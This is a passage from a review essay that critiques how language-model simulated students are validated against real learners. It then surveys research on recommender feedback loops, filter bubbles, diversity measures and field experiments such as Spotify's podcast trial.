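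EduAgent instructs the model to judge first whether the student would get the question right. If so, the model finds the right answer in the lecture, and if not, it picks a likely wrong one. This may produce a realistic score without simulating the misunderstanding that leads a real student to a particular wrong answer.

Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student's errors. In Yusuf's case they would mean:

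- He makes his mistake wherever it applies, so he adds 1/4 and 1/5 to get 2/9.
- His answers and explanations follow from what he is supposed to know, and stay the same when someone rewords the question.
- Outside his weak spots he performs at his own level. He gets 2/7 + 3/7 right, but does not suddenly use algebra he has never learned.

They also distinguish simulating performance from simulating learning. A simulator that reproduces how many pupils fail each question could help an exam board estimate difficulty, even if its pupils never learn anything. But a developer choosing between teaching methods needs simulated pupils who improve at a realistic rate. Yuan and colleagues warn that simulators built from prompts alone often jump from novice to expert. A trainee teacher who practised on such pupils might conclude that one hint is enough, which the paper calls a "pedagogical placebo".

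The proposed remedy is to label each system from E0 to E4 according to how it represents a student's knowledge. E0 means that the designers have not specified what the student knows. At E1 the knowledge is fixed, and at E2 it changes with the student's place in the course. E3 systems have explicit, stable misconceptions, and E4 systems fit both the student's knowledge and the way it changes to data from real learners. AgentSchool seems to belong at E3. The labels would make claims easier to compare, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether systems with higher labels are more accurate.

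### Comparisons with real students

Simulated students have often not been checked against real learners. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that almost half of the studies of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019 included no formal validation. It also describes a comparison of six language models with real students on 20 university algebra questions, in which the models' abilities varied too little to represent a real class. The models answered the questions without playing weak students, so the comparison shows a problem that simulators have to overcome but doesn't measure how well they overcome it.

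The Edu-Theater paper has the largest direct comparison of the systems described here. It uses 51,150 multiple-choice answers by 500 undergraduates on a database course in Australia. Each simulator had access to 90% of a student's answers and predicted the rest. The figures below are for GPT-4.1 mini.

| | Chose the same option as the student | Predicted correctly whether the student was right |
|---|---|---|
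| EduAgent | 65.9% | 70.0% |
| Agent4Edu | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| Edu-Theater | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| Answering every question correctly (estimate) | at least 70.5% | at least 70.5% |

The bottom row is not in the paper, but it follows from the published scores if they pool all the answers. Out of every 1,000 answers, Edu-Theater predicted about 730 correctly. Its F1 score of 83.95%, with right answers as the target, implies that about 705 of those correct predictions were for questions the students got right and about 25 were for questions they got wrong. The students therefore got at least 705 questions right, and a program that always chose the correct option would have matched them on all 705, more often than any of the three simulators did.

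Agent4Edu's original test has the same problem. The system correctly predicted 66.7% of the Chinese students' results, compared with 65.7% for the best older method. By the same calculation, in 1,000 answers it correctly predicted about 659 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Its accuracy came mainly from predicting that students would answer correctly, but wrong answers are the most important ones for a simulated student to reproduce.

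Having a student's past answers improved Edu-Theater's predictions only modestly. On the database course, it correctly predicted 68.9% of results without any past answers, about four percentage points less than with the full history. A full run cost about $39, compared with $59 for Agent4Edu.

In EduAgent's own test, simulated students chose the same answer as the real students, out of four options, 61% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 66% with GPT-4. Removing the real student's past behaviour from the GPT-3.5 version reduced the match to 56%. Removing just the gaze data or just the mental states reduced it to 60%, so each added little to predicting answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict which wrong answer a student will choose.

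The researchers also created 705 virtual students with no real counterparts, and checked whether their traits and behaviour were related as psychologists would expect. Students described as curious scored high on curiosity, with a correlation of 0.92, but this mostly shows that the model followed its prompt. The prompts also drew on the same psychological findings that the researchers used for the check.

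Xiao and Shen also used published findings, drawing up 14 criteria from 13 studies of personality and learning. Their simulated maths students met 10 of the 14. Agreement with general findings is useful, but it doesn't show that a simulated student matches any particular pupil.

Jiang and Zhang tested whether agents could predict how students would change. They simulated 42 of the 110 students who had taken an online course with AI teachers and classmates, and compared the agents' questionnaire scores with the real students' scores after the course. The typical error for confidence in academic ability was 9.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.7 when every student was given the average score from before the course.

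The agents had an advantage because they were given each student's earlier scores, while the baseline used only the group average. A fairer baseline would assume that each student's scores stay the same. The agents had also gone through only the first module of the course. Even so, their predictions differed significantly from the real scores on four of the five traits measured, all except willingness to use technology.

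### Choosing exercises and learning paths

Developers already use simulated students to evaluate systems that choose exercises. One such system is computerised adaptive testing, which picks each question based on earlier answers so that it can estimate ability from a short test. Agent4Edu tested three versions on 100 randomly generated students and reports that they preferred the version experts would expect. However, 42 of the simulated students were satisfied with that version and 39 with each of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

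They also added simulated answers to the data used to train the tests' model of ability, which raised the model's F1 score by 0.2 to 2.4 points. However, the simulated answers came from agents modelled on the students in the test group, so some of the gain may reflect information from those students' real records.

Recommending learning paths depends more heavily on simulation, because a log has no results for sequences that pupils never followed. In *IB-GRPO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained and tested a path recommender on simulated pupils. They simulated the pupils with deep knowledge tracing rather than language-model agents. In this method, a neural network learns from real pupils' logs to predict a pupil's next answer from the earlier ones.

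The main measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that a pupil achieves:

learning effect = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

A pupil who goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 gains 30 of a possible 60 points, which gives a score of 0.5. On data from the learning site Junyi, the new recommender scored 0.77 over 20 steps, compared with 0.50 for the best rival that the researchers ran themselves. On a second dataset, ASSIST09, its lead was only 0.01 (0.59 to 0.58). The researchers did not test any of the paths on real pupils.

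One of the weaker results suggests a problem with the simulated pupils. A simple rule, which always recommended the topic whose estimated mastery was closest to 50%, scored −0.26 on Junyi, meaning that the simulated pupils did worse on the final test than on the first. Real pupils can get discouraged or confused, but it would be surprising if 20 exercises of middling difficulty reliably made them forget what they knew.

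One possible explanation is that the network treats a sign of weakness as a cause of it. In real logs, pupils who get one answer wrong tend to get later ones wrong, because they know less. A simulator that learns this pattern may model the wrong answer itself as harmful, and then reward a recommender for preventing wrong answers.

Suppose Yusuf could follow either of two ten-exercise paths. On the easy path, the fractions already share a denominator, and he gets nine exercises right. On the hard path, the denominators differ, and he gets four right and receives feedback on the rest. A simulator that adds 0.05 to mastery for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one predicts a gain of 0.45 on the easy path and 0.20 on the hard one. If Yusuf gains 0.01 from each easy exercise and 0.04 from each hard one, the true gains are 0.10 and 0.40. A recommender that relied on this simulator would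 choose the easy path, which teaches him a quarter as much as the hard one.

Other errors in how pupils are simulated would favour other bad paths. If simulated pupils master a topic after one hint, the highest-scoring path explains each topic only once, and if they never forget, it leaves out revision. A recommender trained by trial and error is especially likely to find such shortcuts, as the search engine did in Virtual Taobao. A higher score in the same simulator would not reveal them.

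## How a recommender's feedback loop works

A recommender trained on simulated pupils can go wrong because the pupils are unrealistic. A recommender trained on real people can also go wrong, because of its feedback loop, the cycle in which it shapes what people do, retrains on the result, and so shapes what they do next. The loop has five steps:

1. The recommender scores the items and shows each person the few that score highest.
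2. The person clicks, watches, buys or ignores them.
3. The service adds the exposures and the responses to the interaction log.
4. Developers retrain the recommender on the longer log.
5. The recommender shows each person a new list based on the new scores.

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give an example with two people. One likes dramas and horror films, and the other likes dramas and science fiction. By chance, the recommender shows both of them a drama first, and both rate it highly. It then shows them more dramas, which they also rate highly, and ends up treating them as having the same taste. Both people rate honestly, but there are no ratings for horror or science fiction. Retraining usually pools the ratings from every round as if they were independent, so it doesn't account for the missing ratings.

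### Estimates, exposure and tastes

Discussions of narrowing often run together three changes that can happen separately:

- The system's estimate of a taste can drift away from the real taste. The two film fans still like what they always liked, but the recommender has them wrong.
- Exposure can narrow while the taste stays the same. This can happen even if the estimate is right, since a system that correctly predicts a slight preference for crime films may show nothing else.
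- The taste itself can change, because people may come to like what they see often, or get tired of it.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Better data can correct a wrong estimate, but it won't widen exposure if the service always shows the top-scoring items, or restore a taste that has changed. The three problems are also hard to tell apart from a log, since each can produce a growing number of clicks on one topic. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) presents a method for separating people's own preferences from the recommender's influence using a single snapshot of their ratings, but it relies on assumptions about how the recommender affected those ratings.

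Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated several loops one at a time on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users. The platform recommended a video to anyone whose predicted chance of clicking on it was above 50%. In most of the simulations, the users formed two groups, whose average interest in the video was 0.7 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

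In one simulation, users were more likely to click a video if the platform recommended it and less likely if it did not. The predictions ended up about 0.2 too high for the more interested group and 0.2 too low for the less interested group, although nobody's interest had changed. In another, the recommendations changed people's interest, and the two groups moved towards opposite extremes. In a third, people left if the platform did not recommend the video to them, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89, which made the audience more uniform even though no individual had changed.

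A feedback loop can also correct mistakes. When Pagan and colleagues started with a recommender that underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, new data from users' clicks eventually removed the error. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes a similar correction. An intervention gave the system new data and brought its estimates closer to users' real preferences.

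### How a small preference becomes a large majority

In this invented example, Leila clicks on 60% of the science stories she sees and 50% of the sports stories, and these rates never change. Her news app starts by showing her equal numbers of each. After every round, it sets each topic's share of the feed to that topic's share of her clicks in that round.

If the first round has 100 stories, Leila clicks on 30 of the 50 science stories and 25 of the 50 sports stories. Science therefore gets 30/55, or 55%, of the next round. It then has two advantages, a higher click rate and more stories to click on, so its share rises to 59% in the round after that. The odds of science, meaning its share divided by the share of sport, follow a simple rule:

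next odds = current odds × 0.6 / 0.5 = current odds × 1.2

The odds start at 1 and reach 1.2ⁿ after n rounds. Science makes up 71% of the feed after 5 rounds, 86% after 10 and 97% after 20.

The app's estimate of Leila's taste is wrong because it counts her clicks without dividing them by the number of stories she saw. Dividing would have given rates of 60% for science and 50% for sport in every round. But correct rates would not necessarily have kept sports stories in the feed. An app designed to maximise clicks would use them to show only science straight away, even though this would raise Leila's clicks only from 55 per 100 stories, with a balanced feed, to 60.

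Now suppose the app picks a fixed share of the stories at random, half from each topic, and counts clicks on them like any other clicks.

| Share of science in the feed | No random stories | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 5 rounds | 71% | 66% | 62% |
| After 10 rounds | 86% | 73% | 65% |
| After 20 rounds | 97% | 77% | 66% |
| In the long run | 100% | 77% | 66% |

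The random stories reserve some space for sport, and Leila's clicks on the random sports stories also raise sport's share in the next round. As a result, science stops at 66% of the feed in the last column. If the app left those clicks out of retraining, science would climb to 90%, filling all of the personalised 80% and half of the random 20%. The random stories reduce Leila's clicks by about three per 100 stories.

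Random choice works well here because Leila likes both topics. In a catalogue of thousands of items, most random picks would suit her badly. Krauth and colleagues note that showing only random items would break the loop but make the recommendations unacceptably poor. They propose reweighting the log instead, using the probability that the system would recommend each item given the data it had at the time. In their simulations, this improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did. Reweighting can also reduce homogenisation, in which different people come to see or choose the same things. But it acts directly on the estimate of people's tastes, and the service must still decide how varied a list to show them.

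In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tested the effects of retraining when users' tastes stay fixed. They simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving each round, and trained each recommender either once or in every round. They then measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under perfect recommendations.

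When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they were trained repeatedly, it kept growing beyond that level for every recommender except one that picked at random, and users were no better off. The users who got the least value from the recommendations generally had the most excess overlap. Since tastes were fixed in both versions, retraining is the likely cause. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, 2020) also found in simulations that the loop makes users more alike and changes how the system represents their tastes, generally with stronger effects on a minority group.

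### When tastes change too

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if recommendations change users' tastes. In their model, a user's interest in each item, which can be a whole category, is a number, positive for liking and negative for disliking, with no upper or lower limit. After each round of recommendations and clicks, both the recommender's model and the user's interests may change.

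They treat interest as a dynamical system, which means that a rule, possibly with an element of chance, determines its next value from its current one. They measure how far a user has moved from where they started:

distance = √(sum over all items of (current interest − starting interest)²)

If someone's interest in two topics goes from 0.5 and −0.2 to 3.5 and −4.2, the distance between their old and new interests is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A shift toward dislike adds as much to this distance as an equal shift toward liking. Interest is degenerate if the distance grows without limit. In weak degeneracy, the distance eventually passes any given limit but may fall back below it. In strong degeneracy, it eventually passes any given limit and stays above it.

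Jiang and colleagues use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest, and "filter bubble" for the recommender's limited selection of content. Other researchers use the terms differently. Pappalardo and colleagues, for example, define an echo chamber as an environment that reinforces opinions or choices within a group.

To study the echo chamber alone, Jiang and colleagues take away the recommender's choice by showing the same item for ever. In the simplest version of their model,

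next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Suppose b is 0 and interest starts at 1. If k is 0.1, each showing strengthens the interest, which reaches 2.6 after 10 showings and 117 after 50. If k is −0.1, each showing weakens it, and it falls to 0.35 after 10 showings and almost to zero after 50. Whether interest grows without limit therefore depends on how the person reacts to repetition, and the recommender controls only how often the item appears.

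They also prove two results for a more general case, in which each showing changes interest by a random amount that may depend on the current level of interest. Given a technical condition, weak degeneracy is certain if interest can always rise when it is above some level and can always fall when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that the changes have a maximum size and that, once interest is extreme enough, the average change makes it more extreme by at least a fixed amount.

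Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild. The conditions for weak degeneracy are mild, but they prove little. A taste that boredom constantly pulls back could still meet them if a rare run of chance events could push it past any limit, perhaps after millions of years. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people fear, but proving it requires assuming that extreme interests tend to reinforce themselves, which is the point in dispute.

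In one study of the filter bubble, a simulated user was shown five items at a time from a set of 100, for 5,000 rounds. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it changed that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. The amount varied at random between items, and for about half of them a click lowered interest. Every recommender except one that picked at random soon concentrated on the five items for which clicks raised interest most, where interest was most likely to keep growing.

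Accurate information about the user made this worse. Interests changed fastest under a recommender that had exact information about which interests would grow fastest, and next fastest under one that had exact information about the user's current interests. They changed more slowly under two algorithms that had to learn the user's interests by trial and error, and slowest under random recommendations.

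*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) shows that the outcome also depends on the recommender's goal. In its model, each showing pulls a person's taste towards an item they like, and the pull is stronger the more they like it. If someone's liking for an item starts at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the step size is 0.2, showing it repeatedly raises their liking to 0.82 after five rounds and 0.96 after ten. A recommender can therefore get high ratings by repeating anything a person mildly likes, without learning much about them.

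Dean and Morgenstern also show how a recommender could please people while leaving their tastes roughly unchanged. Given a person's initial taste and a varied enough catalogue, it can choose a mix of items whose effects on that taste cancel out. In a simple case, someone who likes comedies and thrillers equally will keep doing so, on average, if both appear equally often.

Tastes can also move without running away. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a news reader whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 and 1. Each article is either for (+1) or against (−1), and

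next opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article

The three weights add up to 1. The first term anchors the reader to their original opinion, so their opinion settles at a limit. Readers are more likely to click on an article the closer it is to their opinion. The recommender mostly shows articles from the side that has had the higher click rate.

The table applies their formulas to a reader with an original opinion of 0.33, using one of their settings (α = 0.2, β = 0.7, γ = 0.1). It assumes the recommender settles on the side the reader already leans towards.

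| Articles picked at random | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 73% |
| 40% | 0.42 | 63% |
| 100% | 0.22 | 50% |

More randomness reduces distortion but also reduces clicks. Chance early in the process can also change the outcome for readers with mild opinions. If the recommender in the top row happened to settle on the opposing side, the same reader would end up at −0.08, slightly against the position they first favoured.

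These models reach different conclusions because they assume different rules for how tastes change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that researchers can learn such rules from data or borrow them from existing models, such as models of how people influence one another's opinions. The three models here use assumed rules, so they show what could happen to people's tastes but not how often it happens.

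### Exploration and new items

Exploration means showing an item to find out how people respond, even though another item has a higher predicted score. It limited the narrowing of Leila's feed, but it is less reliable if tastes change. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the rankings of the recommender that knew the user's current interests, those interests became extreme faster, because the noise uncovered items that clicks reinforced more strongly than the original favourites. More noise slowed the process. If the catalogue is fixed, even purely random recommendations only delay it, because at least one item must keep being recommended for ever.

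Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend combining continuous exploration with a growing supply of new items, so that the service can limit how often a user sees each item. A service that shows a user five items per round, and no item more than ten times, needs one new item every two rounds. In their simulations, new items helped only if the recommender showed them. An algorithm that always showed unseen items first stopped the runaway even when the supply of new items slowed over time, while one that explored less needed a steady supply. The recommenders that were given the user's interests in advance, or how fast those interests would grow, did not stop it at any rate of supply tested.

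This remedy depends on the assumption that interest in one item does not affect interest in another. If Ruth is interested in heist films generally, a new heist film continues the old pattern, and limiting how often she sees each film changes nothing. The service would have to keep adding new kinds of film, which is much harder. In the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, ten new items arrived in every round, and they did not prevent homogenisation either.

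Tests on live services provide some evidence that exploration benefits users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a four-week test on a real platform in which the number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in line with the number of items the system could discover, and the loss grew over time. The platform estimated satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers. Exploration need not be random. In the live test in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), a more selective method made more items available for recommendation with fewer exploratory showings, and users were more satisfied with the new items they saw. These results concern satisfaction and the size of the catalogue, so they do not show that any one person's feed became more varied.

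### What can interrupt the loop

Leila's feed narrows completely only if her click rates never change and the app is her only source of stories. Boredom would change her click rates. Suppose her click rate for science falls by 4 points for every 10 points that science gains above half the feed. When science reaches 75% of the feed, she clicks on 50% of the science stories, the same rate as for sport, and science's share stops growing. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations. But boredom widens a feed only if the recommender has something different to offer and the person stays long enough to see it.

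Searching can have the same effect as random exploration. If a fifth of the stories Leila sees come from her own searches, split evenly between the topics, and the app also learns from those clicks, science again levels off at 66%. But people often search for what they already like, and if Leila searched only for science, her feed would narrow faster.

Friends can also introduce someone to new things or reinforce a shared taste. Rossi and colleagues left this influence out of their model, and they cite studies of Facebook in which people's social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did.

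People's own habits can also narrow what they consume. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, using records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm users. The recommenders retrained every month. The simulated users sometimes followed a recommendation and otherwise chose from a set that was 40% generally popular items, 40% their own past favourites and 20% unfamiliar items.

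Individual diversity, the variety in what each person consumed, fell over time at every setting, from users always following recommendations to never following them. When users never followed recommendations, the recommender could not have caused the fall, so it must have come from how the researchers modelled people's own choices, which included a large share of old favourites.

On Last.fm, users who followed recommendations more often had more varied listening than those who followed them less. For at least one recommender, this was because they spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew, not because they discovered new ones. To show that a recommender caused a fall in variety over time, researchers therefore need to compare what people chose with what the same people would have chosen without it, or with a different recommender.

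## Measures of narrowing and experiments on real users

Whether a recommender has narrowed what someone sees can depend on how researchers measure variety. The popular term for the problem, "filter bubble", is too broad to determine which measure to use. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* that Eli Pariser, who made the term famous in a 2011 book, used it for several different worries, including confirmation bias and the loss of chance discoveries.

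### Defining narrowing

Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, proposed a testable definition of a technological filter bubble, which Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues (2025) quote in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!*. A bubble forms when the recommendations someone receives become less varied over time, in any dimension of diversity, because of choices made by the parties with a stake in the recommendations. Narrowing means the same decrease, whatever its cause.

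The definition concerns exposure, so someone who reads only the science stories in a varied feed is not in a filter bubble. It also requires the feed to narrow over time, so a feed that has stayed 90% science since the first day does not meet it. Narrowing on any dimension counts, so a news feed that covers more topics every month could still meet the definition if its political range shrinks. A claim that a feed has narrowed therefore needs to specify the dimension.

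Albert and colleagues analysed 40 studies of filter bubbles and found three recurring types. Some studies looked at what the recommender offered, some at what people clicked or consumed, and some at people's preferences. Albert and colleagues think these differences partly explain why the findings conflict.

### Counts, entropy and overlap

The simplest measure of variety is the number of categories in a person's feed. It ignores proportions, so a feed with 99 science stories and one sports story scores two, the same as a feed split equally between the two.

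Shannon entropy takes the proportions into account:

entropy = −sum over categories of (share × log₂ share)

An equal split between two categories has an entropy of 1 bit, and an equal split among four has 2 bits. The feed with 99 science stories and one sports story has only 0.08 bits. Leila's news feed starts with equal amounts of science and sport, so its entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.58 bits after ten rounds and to about 0.2 after twenty. This is narrowing in the strict sense because the variety of what she is shown falls over time.

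Researchers can calculate entropy for each person and take the average, which measures individual diversity. They can also calculate it for everyone's pooled choices, which measures aggregate diversity. Another common measure of the pooled choices is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item is equally popular and approaches 1 if a single item in a large catalogue accounts for every choice. To compare two people, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of items both consumed divided by the number that at least one consumed.

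These measures can move in opposite directions. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, gives an example with four users and four items. At first, each user consumes a different item, but then a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B.

| | One person each on A, B, C and D | All four people on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy per person | 0 bits | 1 bit |
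| Items across the group | 4 | 2 |
| Entropy across the group | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Gini coefficient across the group | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average Jaccard overlap between two people | 0 | 1 |

Everyone's own consumption has become more varied, but the group's has become less varied. If each person counts equally, the two entropies are linked:

entropy across the group = average entropy per person + average difference between each person and the group

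This gives 2 = 0 + 2 before the change and 1 = 1 + 0 afterwards. Each person gained one bit of variety, but the differences between people shrank by two bits.

Aggregate diversity alone can't reveal homogenisation. If all four people consumed A, B, C and D equally, the equation would be 2 = 2 + 0. The group's entropy would be as high as at the start, although everyone now consumed the same things.

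### Filter bubbles and homogenisation

People often blame recommenders both for shutting each person in a separate world and for making everyone alike. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, separate these effects by placing every item on a single scale of genre. They then calculate two quantities:

- inter-user diversity = the variance of users' average positions on the scale
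- intra-user diversity = the average variance of the items that each user consumes

One approach defines the strength of the filter bubble as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, and homogeneity as 1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²).

Suppose the scale runs from −10 for pure action to 10 for pure drama. Ruth watches films at −6 and −4, and Malik watches films at 4 and 6. Their averages are −5 and 5, so inter-user diversity is 25, while intra-user diversity is 1. The filter bubble score is 25 and homogeneity is 0.04. A recommender then steers both towards the middle, so that Ruth watches films at −2 and 0 and Malik at 0 and 2. Both kinds of diversity are now 1. The filter bubble score has dropped to 1 and homogeneity has risen to 0.71, but neither person watches a wider range than before.

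Anwar and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with 1,000 users. Recommenders based on past consumption made users more alike without much changing the range of items each user consumed. Most users had tastes near the middle of the scale, so items suited to those tastes became popular and the recommenders promoted them further. Users with unusual tastes moved furthest from what they preferred.

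Giving users accurate information about genre had the opposite effect, because they could find items close to their tastes and kept to them. The researchers also designed a recommender that promotes items that are popular for their genre. It widened the range of items each user chose and made users' choices more alike. A news service that wants its readers to see many viewpoints and share a common set of stories might prefer this combination.

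### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Spotify tested the effect of personalisation on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home page showed each user a row of ten podcasts. In one group, a neural network chose podcasts to suit the user's music listening and demographic details. In the other, the row contained the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. The row disappeared once a user had played or followed any podcast.

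Holtz and colleagues found that personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The increase came entirely from new listeners. The number of people who played at least one podcast rose by 36.3%, while people who would have listened with or without personalisation played slightly fewer.

To measure individual diversity, the researchers calculated the entropy of each user's streams across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who listened to anything, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalisation. But the personalised row also attracted people who would not otherwise have listened, whose habits may have been different. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either version, and found that personalisation reduced their entropy by 11.3%.

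In the same trial, average entropy fell by 11% among users who played something but rose by 21.2% across all users, including those who played nothing. Someone who plays nothing has an entropy of zero, so every new listener with any variety raises the average across all users. There were 1.363 times as many listeners, and their average entropy was 0.885 times its previous level, so total entropy was about 1.21 times what it was.

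The category labels add some uncertainty. Podcast makers choose the labels, and a show can have several. The researchers split each stream equally among a show's labels, so a listener who played only one episode would have an entropy of 2 bits if the show had four labels and zero if it had one. Part of the fall in entropy could reflect a shift towards shows with fewer labels, and the researchers could not tell how much.

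Listeners also became less alike. Holtz and colleagues compared each listener's mix of categories with the average mix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for mixes with no category in common:

diversity across users = average of (1 − cosine similarity)²

This measure rose by 6.0%, from 0.710 to 0.753. The rise is related to the fall in individual diversity, because people can move further from the average just by listening to fewer categories. For example, if the average mix covers four categories equally, a person who listens to two of them scores 0.09 and a person who listens to one scores 0.25. Listeners therefore differed more from one another, but the group as a whole did not necessarily listen to a wider range.

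Users in the personalised group also played 10.5% more podcasts from outside the home page, such as from search and their own libraries. Among people who listened that way, the entropy of those streams was 3.3% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalisation may have affected what people looked for. A simpler possibility is that some people found a show on the home page and later returned to it through their library.

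The effects shrank quickly after the trial ended, and some disappeared. This suggests that the personalised row changed what people were exposed to more than it changed their tastes. However, the number of podcasts on the home page also varied in the following months, which makes the later figures harder to interpret.

The trial shows that personalisation can reduce the variety of what people consume even without retraining, but it did not test a feedback loop. Spotify calculated both sets of recommendations from data collected before the trial and did not update them, so users' actions could not change what they saw next, except by making the row disappear. The trial also compared two groups over the same two weeks, so it can't show whether any individual's listening narrowed over time.

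Holtz and colleagues also cite an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, which found that the listening people chose for themselves was more varied than listening driven by algorithms. Users with varied listening were also less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety helps to keep users, a recommender that increases listening now but makes it less varied could lose customers later. But people who like the service more may also explore it more, so variety may not be what keeps them.

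### The opposite pattern in a shop

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users. The experiment compared a site without recommendations with versions that used collaborative filtering, based either on what other customers had viewed or on what they had bought.

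The recommendations reduced aggregate diversity in a wide range of product categories, and the effect was larger for lists based on purchases. But individual diversity did not always fall, and could rise. An analysis of which products people bought together showed that recommendations helped customers explore new kinds of product, but similar customers explored the same ones.

Less popular products sold more than before but still lost market share. For example, a shop might sell 100 niche items and 900 popular ones without recommendations, and 110 niche items and 1,090 popular ones with them. Niche sales would rise by 10%, but their share would fall from 10% to 9.2%. A researcher measuring shares would report greater concentration, even though a small producer might welcome the extra sales.

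Fleder and Hosanagar had anticipated this pattern in a theoretical model and simulation. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) shows that recommenders can lead each person to new products while leading many people to the same ones. Collaborative filtering relies on past sales or views, so it has difficulty recommending a product that few people have bought or seen.

### Personalised news

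In news, the evidence on individual diversity is closer to the evidence from Spotify. In *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) describe an experiment with a major German news outlet that compared automated recommendations with a human editor's choices from December 2017 to April 2018. They report that personalised recommendations reduced the variety of what people read. According to Holtz and colleagues, the reduction also spread to parts of the site that were not personalised.

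The algorithm could attract more engagement than the editor, but only when it had enough data about the reader. The editor did better with breaking news and with readers for whom the system had little data. Extra data helped the algorithm at first, but the benefit soon diminished.

### Why the experiments disagree

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the algorithms, settings and measures differed. Spotify's algorithm inferred users' interest in podcasts from the music they played, while the retailer's used what customers had viewed or bought. Lee and Hosanagar note that lists based on purchases tend to suggest products that go together. A customer who buys a tent may then see a sleeping bag, and buying it would add variety to the basket.

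The measures also capture different kinds of variety. Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread across products, while Holtz and colleagues measured how listening was spread across categories. A person who moves from one famous crime podcast to five obscure ones listens to more podcasts, but all in the same category.

Another likely reason is that the experiments had different baselines. The retailer compared recommendations with none, and Spotify compared personalised recommendations with a list of popular shows. A single recommender could produce both patterns, as in this invented extension of the four-user example:

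| | No recommendations | Personalised recommendations | Popular list for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the four people consume | A; B; C; D | A; B; A and C; B and D | A and B, all four people |
| Entropy per person | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Entropy across the group | 2 bits | 1.81 bits | 1 bit |

The different baselines may explain why the results differ. Personalisation sometimes raised individual diversity and lowered aggregate diversity in the shop, where it was compared with no recommendations. On Spotify, where it was compared with the popular list, it lowered individual diversity and made people less alike. Neither experiment compared personalisation with both baselines, so this explanation remains untested. The German news experiment used a third baseline, an editor's selection, and editors may deliberately choose a range of subjects.

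Barlacchi and colleagues cite a retail field experiment by Wang and colleagues, published in 2024, as evidence that recommendations can steer individuals towards a more uniform set of items. This differs from Lee and Hosanagar's retail findings, so the type of business alone does not determine the result.

### Following recommendations over time

These experiments measured what people consumed. *How Should We Measure Filter Bubbles?* (Michiels and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the definition of narrowing by tracking the recommendations themselves, on two western European news websites that used collaborative filtering. The variety of topics recommended to a user fell slightly in the first weeks after sign-up. Michiels and colleagues found no evidence that political variety fell.

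One might expect a small early fall as a recommender learns a new user's interests. A feedback loop that kept narrowing the feed would probably have a longer-lasting effect. But the study was observational, so changes in users' habits or in the news could have affected the results, although its statistical model was designed to account for such influences. The findings also come from only two websites, where readers could still find other stories on their own.

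### Simulated loops and the diversity paradox

The diversity paradox is a rise in individual diversity combined with a fall in aggregate diversity. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a feedback loop produces it, using the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. A statistical model, not a language model, simulated two years of shopping across 1,561 product categories, and the recommenders were retrained every month.

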